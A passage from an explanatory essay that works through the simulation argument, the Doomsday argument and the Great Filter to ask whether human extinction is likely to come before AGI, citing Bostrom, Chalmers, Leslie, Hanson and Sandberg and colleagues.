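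In 2003 Nick Bostrom, who later examined the evolutionary argument for AI with Shulman, published an argument about "ancestor simulations". These are computer simulations that an advanced civilisation might run of its own history, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. He gave a formula for the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated:

f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1)

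Here p is the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach technological maturity, which would give them powerful enough computers. N is the average number of times a mature civilisation simulates its whole history, and H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures.

Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand matures, but each one that does runs a million simulations. Then pN is 1,000, and 1,000 of every 1,001 people are simulated. A million simulations might be easy to run. Bostrom estimated that a mature civilisation that turned one planet's resources into computers could simulate everything people have ever thought and felt in one second, using less than a millionth of the computers' processing power.

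So f is very close to 1 unless p or N is tiny. If nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, and we have no evidence that we are exceptions, we should assume that we are simulated too. Bostrom concluded that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our stage reaches technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
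3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrected a mistake in the formula. H cancels only if about as many people live in a civilisation before it runs simulations as live in one that never runs them. Suppose 10 trillion people live in a civilisation that never runs a simulation, and 100 billion live in another that simulates its history once. The formula implies that one third of all people are simulated, but the actual share is only about 1%. The conclusion survives as long as the two populations don't differ by an astronomical factor, such as more than a million. A civilisation with 20 billion people alive at any time would have to last about 100 million years without maturing for its total population to exceed 100 billion by that factor.

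The argument also assumes that a computer could be conscious. If Seth is right that only living things can be, there are no simulated people to count. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, therefore concludes only that either we are probably simulated or there is a "sim blocker", such as conscious simulations being impossible. He thinks even sceptics should take the simulation hypothesis seriously. If they give a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible and an independent 10% chance that civilisations would make many of them, there is still a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

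### Failing to mature is not the same as dying out

Extinction is the usual explanation for why almost no civilisation would mature, but the fraction that mature would be just as low if civilisations survived for billions of years without ever managing to build the technology. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom mentions both explanations and says that if we were billions of years away from being able to create such simulations, we would be more likely never to get there, because we would have more time to die out first.

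Even if nearly all civilisations died out before maturing, they might still build AGI first, because maturity requires much more than AGI. A civilisation might build AGI and die out a century later, perhaps because of the AGI, without simulating its ancestors. But Bostrom guesses that maturity could come fairly soon after superintelligence, which would leave less time for extinction between AGI and maturity.

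The argument alone gives no reason to think that early failure is more likely than the other two possibilities. Bostrom (2025) writes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that there is no very strong evidence for or against any of the three, and that many people who find one of them obvious are overconfident. He prefers not to give a number, but Harris writes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has defended a probability of around 20% that we are simulated.

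Early failure would become more likely if we discovered a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, and less likely if we came close to maturity ourselves without finding one. We therefore need to know about particular dangers before we can use the simulation argument to predict extinction.

Some critics reject the simulation argument. Birch, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, finds no good reason to believe its conclusion. A common objection is that if we are simulated, what we know about computers may be false outside the simulation. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the third statement is true, and if we aren't, we can trust our evidence about computers and the argument holds.

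### Would simulators stop us?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz used the simulation argument against Chalmers's case for superintelligence. Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, claims that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, superintelligence would already exist and we would be doomed. As Chalmers summarises it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. If superintelligence is likely to arise, it has probably arisen already, and superintelligent beings have created more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones.
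2. So we are probably simulated.
3. Our creators would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.
4. So a catastrophe will probably stop us from building one.

Chalmers replies that most simulations would probably run unobserved. Scientists already leave simulations running overnight and look at the statistics in the morning, and superintelligent beings might run millions of universes in the same way. An AI inside a simulation would be most dangerous if it could influence an observer, so an unobserved simulation would pose little threat and its creators would have no need to destroy it.

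This is a reasonable answer to Prinz, but simulators might have other motives. Bostrom suggests that they might end simulated civilisations that used too much computing power, which could happen automatically with nobody watching. He also cites Preston Greene's argument that if we found experimental evidence that we were simulated, our history would no longer resemble an unsimulated one, and the simulators might lose interest and shut the simulation down.

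All of this is guesswork about beings whose aims we don't know. Even if Prinz is right about those aims, his argument concerns machines far more intelligent than people. Simulators who feared superintelligence might still let us build a machine only as capable as a person, so AGI could come before the catastrophe.

Prinz also suggests that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy us first. Chalmers answers "Perhaps so, perhaps not", since he claims only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, and he counts a catastrophe as one such "defeater". The objection therefore doesn't refute his argument, but his reply leaves open how likely such a catastrophe is.

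### The Doomsday argument

Brandon Carter, the physicist who suspected that intelligence arose by luck, also thought of the Doomsday argument. The philosopher John Leslie developed it, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at a similar argument independently.

In the simplest version, we imagine everyone who will ever live lined up in order of birth. If we can treat ourselves as a random sample from the line, we can be 95% confident that we are not in the first 5%, and so that at least 5% of all births have already happened.

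About 117 billion people had been born by 2022, according to PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, an estimate that relies on rough assumptions for most of prehistory. If that is at least 5% of the total, the total is at most

117 billion / 0.05 = 2,340 billion

which leaves at most 2,223 billion births to come. At 130 million births a year, roughly the present rate, they would last about 17,000 years.

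By the same reasoning, if n people have been born so far and b are born each year, the chance that births end within t years is bt / (n + bt).

| Years from now | Chance that births have ended |
|---|---|
| 24 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 36% |
| 900 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 85% |
| 17,100 | 95% |

Someone who accepts this argument should therefore still expect AGI to come before extinction if AGI is likely to arrive by 2050, or even within the next few centuries. Extinction is more likely to come first only if AGI takes more than about 900 years.

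Still, 10% in a century is higher than either group in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for extinction by 2100, though the 10% covers every possible cause, including AGI. An essay on the website Edge uses similar reasoning to predict that humanity will probably die out within a million years, and points out that this reasoning can't show whether AI will be responsible.

The result also depends heavily on counting births rather than years. If we count years, and our species is about 200,000 years old, the chance that it ends in the next century is only about 0.05%. The two figures differ so much because far more people are born each year now than in most of prehistory. The argument gives no clear reason to prefer one count to the other.

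### Leslie's version

Leslie's version starts from what we already believe about our prospects and then updates it. Suppose there are two possibilities:

- **Short future:** births end in a century, after 130 billion people in total.
- **Long future:** births continue for about a million years, and 130 trillion people live in total.

Suppose we initially give a 1% chance to the short future, in which 130 billion people ever live, and a 99% chance to the long one, in which 130 trillion do. If we are a random sample of everyone who ever lives, our exact place in the birth order is a thousand times as likely in the short future as in the long one. This raises the odds of the short future from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%.

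This is far more alarming than a limit of 17,000 years, and if AGI takes centuries to build, extinction seems likely to come well before it. But the factor of a thousand applies to every way that births could end within a century, including AGI killing everyone. Suppose we start with a 1% chance that something else kills everyone before AGI, a 5% chance that AGI kills everyone, and a 94% chance of a long future. After the update, these become about 16%, 82% and 2%. Extinction before AGI is much more likely than it was, but extinction caused by AGI is still five times as likely.

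That calculation counts only humans. If thinking machines count too, and an AGI that killed everyone would go on to create trillions of them, the total number of observers would be large. The calculation would then not raise the probability of an AGI catastrophe, and the chance that something else kills everyone before AGI would rise to about 91%. The result therefore depends heavily on whom we count as an observer like ourselves, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

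The choice of which observers to count also affects what "doom" means. Bostrom and Kulczycki note that if the argument covers every kind of observer, it supports the claim that few civilisations mature. If it leaves out our technologically advanced descendants, it supports only the claim that few civilisations have vastly more people than ours before they mature. In that second case, humanity might turn into something else instead of dying out.

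### Are we a random sample?

The Doomsday argument would have given early humans the wrong answer, which is a common complaint about it, but it has failed no more often than it should. Anyone among the first 5.85 billion people would have set a 95% limit below 117 billion on the number of people who will ever be born, and we have already passed that limit. Those people are exactly 5% of everyone born so far, which is the failure rate a 95% limit allows.

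Treating ourselves as a random sample is harder to justify. The Edge essay argues that scientists make this kind of assumption all the time. When physicists detect an electron, for example, they don't seriously consider that it might belong to a hydrogen atom a mile away, because the chance of finding an atom's electron that far from its proton is tiny, but not zero. But quantum theory supplies the probabilities for the electron, whereas no theory describes a random process that assigned each of us a place in the birth order.

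Under the self-indication assumption, our existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The long future contains a thousand times as many people, so our existence favours it by a factor of a thousand. This exactly cancels Leslie's update and returns the chance of the short future to 1%. Self-indication has strange consequences of its own, but since a disputed assumption can change the answer from 91% to 1%, we have good reason not to rely on the Doomsday argument for either figure.

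### The Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" There are so many stars that other civilisations ought to have appeared, and some of them should have reached us or done something we could see. Yet nobody has found a sign of one, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox.

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, saw the apparent absence of civilisations spreading across the universe as a possible warning. He listed nine stages on the way to such a civilisation, including the right kind of star system, simple cells, sex, animals that use tools, and our present stage. If no civilisation has completed them all, at least one step must be extremely unlikely. Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly everything from reaching the last stage. We may have been lucky enough to pass most of it already, but if most of it is still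 ahead, we probably won't get through.

Suppose there are 10²¹ stars close enough for an expanding civilisation to have reached us, and that one star in a billion produces a civilisation like ours. That makes a trillion civilisations, so if none has spread, each one's chance of spreading is probably no more than a few in a trillion. But if only one star in 10²¹ produces such a civilisation, ours may be the only one, and the absence of others gives us no reason to worry about our own chances.

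Evidence that life is common would therefore be bad news. Hanson thinks that most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. He suggested that about eleven steps with an average chance of 1 in 100 would be enough, giving a combined chance of 1 in 10²². One of those steps was avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonising space.

A filter ahead of us wouldn't have to involve extinction. Travel between stars might be much harder than it looks, in which case civilisations could survive for a very long time at home. Disasters would also have to destroy almost every civilisation to explain the silence, because if 99% of a trillion civilisations destroyed themselves, ten billion would be left.

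### Why AI doesn't explain the silence

AI killing its makers would not by itself explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, because the AI could spread through space itself. Hanson expected that within a few centuries it might be possible to build machine intelligences that weigh less than a kilogram, travel between stars and copy themselves. If AIs usually replaced their makers, we should expect to see signs of their activity, such as solar collectors surrounding stars, unless nearly all of those AIs also died out or left almost no visible trace.

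So if some danger ahead of us destroys nearly every civilisation, it probably strikes before they build AGI or stops the AGI as well. Hanson made a similar point about ecological collapse, which could explain the silence only if it happened before machine intelligence ended civilisations' dependence on biology. The Great Filter could therefore be the strongest of the three arguments that extinction comes first, but only if a large part of the filter is still ahead.

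### How uncertainty weakens the puzzle

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence should not surprise us much. Estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy usually rely on the Drake equation:

N = R × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ is the fraction with planets, and nₑ is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of those whose civilisations we could detect. L is how many years such a civilisation remains detectable.

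People often estimate the number of civilisations using a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little they know. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem by multiplying nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives an average of one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that such a galaxy is empty is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor varies over its whole range, the chance rises to about 21%, because a few very low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

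The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how often life begins, for which Sandberg and colleagues think reasonable estimates could span 200 orders of magnitude. Their ranges give a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. After accounting for the fact that we have found no sign of aliens, they put the chances at 53–99.6% and 39–85%. The higher figures rely on the absence of alien colonies, while the failure to pick up radio signals from nearby stars makes little difference.

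The silence also barely lowers their estimate of how long civilisations last. It reduces the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, depending on which observations they use, but reduces the median estimate of a detectable civilisation's lifetime by about half at most. This is because it was already plausible that life was extremely rare, whereas a disaster that hits nearly every civilisation would need to be far more reliable than any we know of. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

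Self-indication favours hypotheses on which more civilisations reach our stage, so it shifts probability towards a Great Filter that is ahead of us rather than behind us. Someone who uses self-indication to reject the Doomsday argument therefore has more reason to worry about the Great Filter, though that filter could be a limit on space travel instead of extinction.

Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would no longer hold if scientists reduced the uncertainty about the steps that led to us to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that had begun independently of life on Earth would greatly reduce that uncertainty, unless the two planets had shared some unusual condition. It would suggest that life begins easily, but the later steps to intelligence might still be rare enough to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations.
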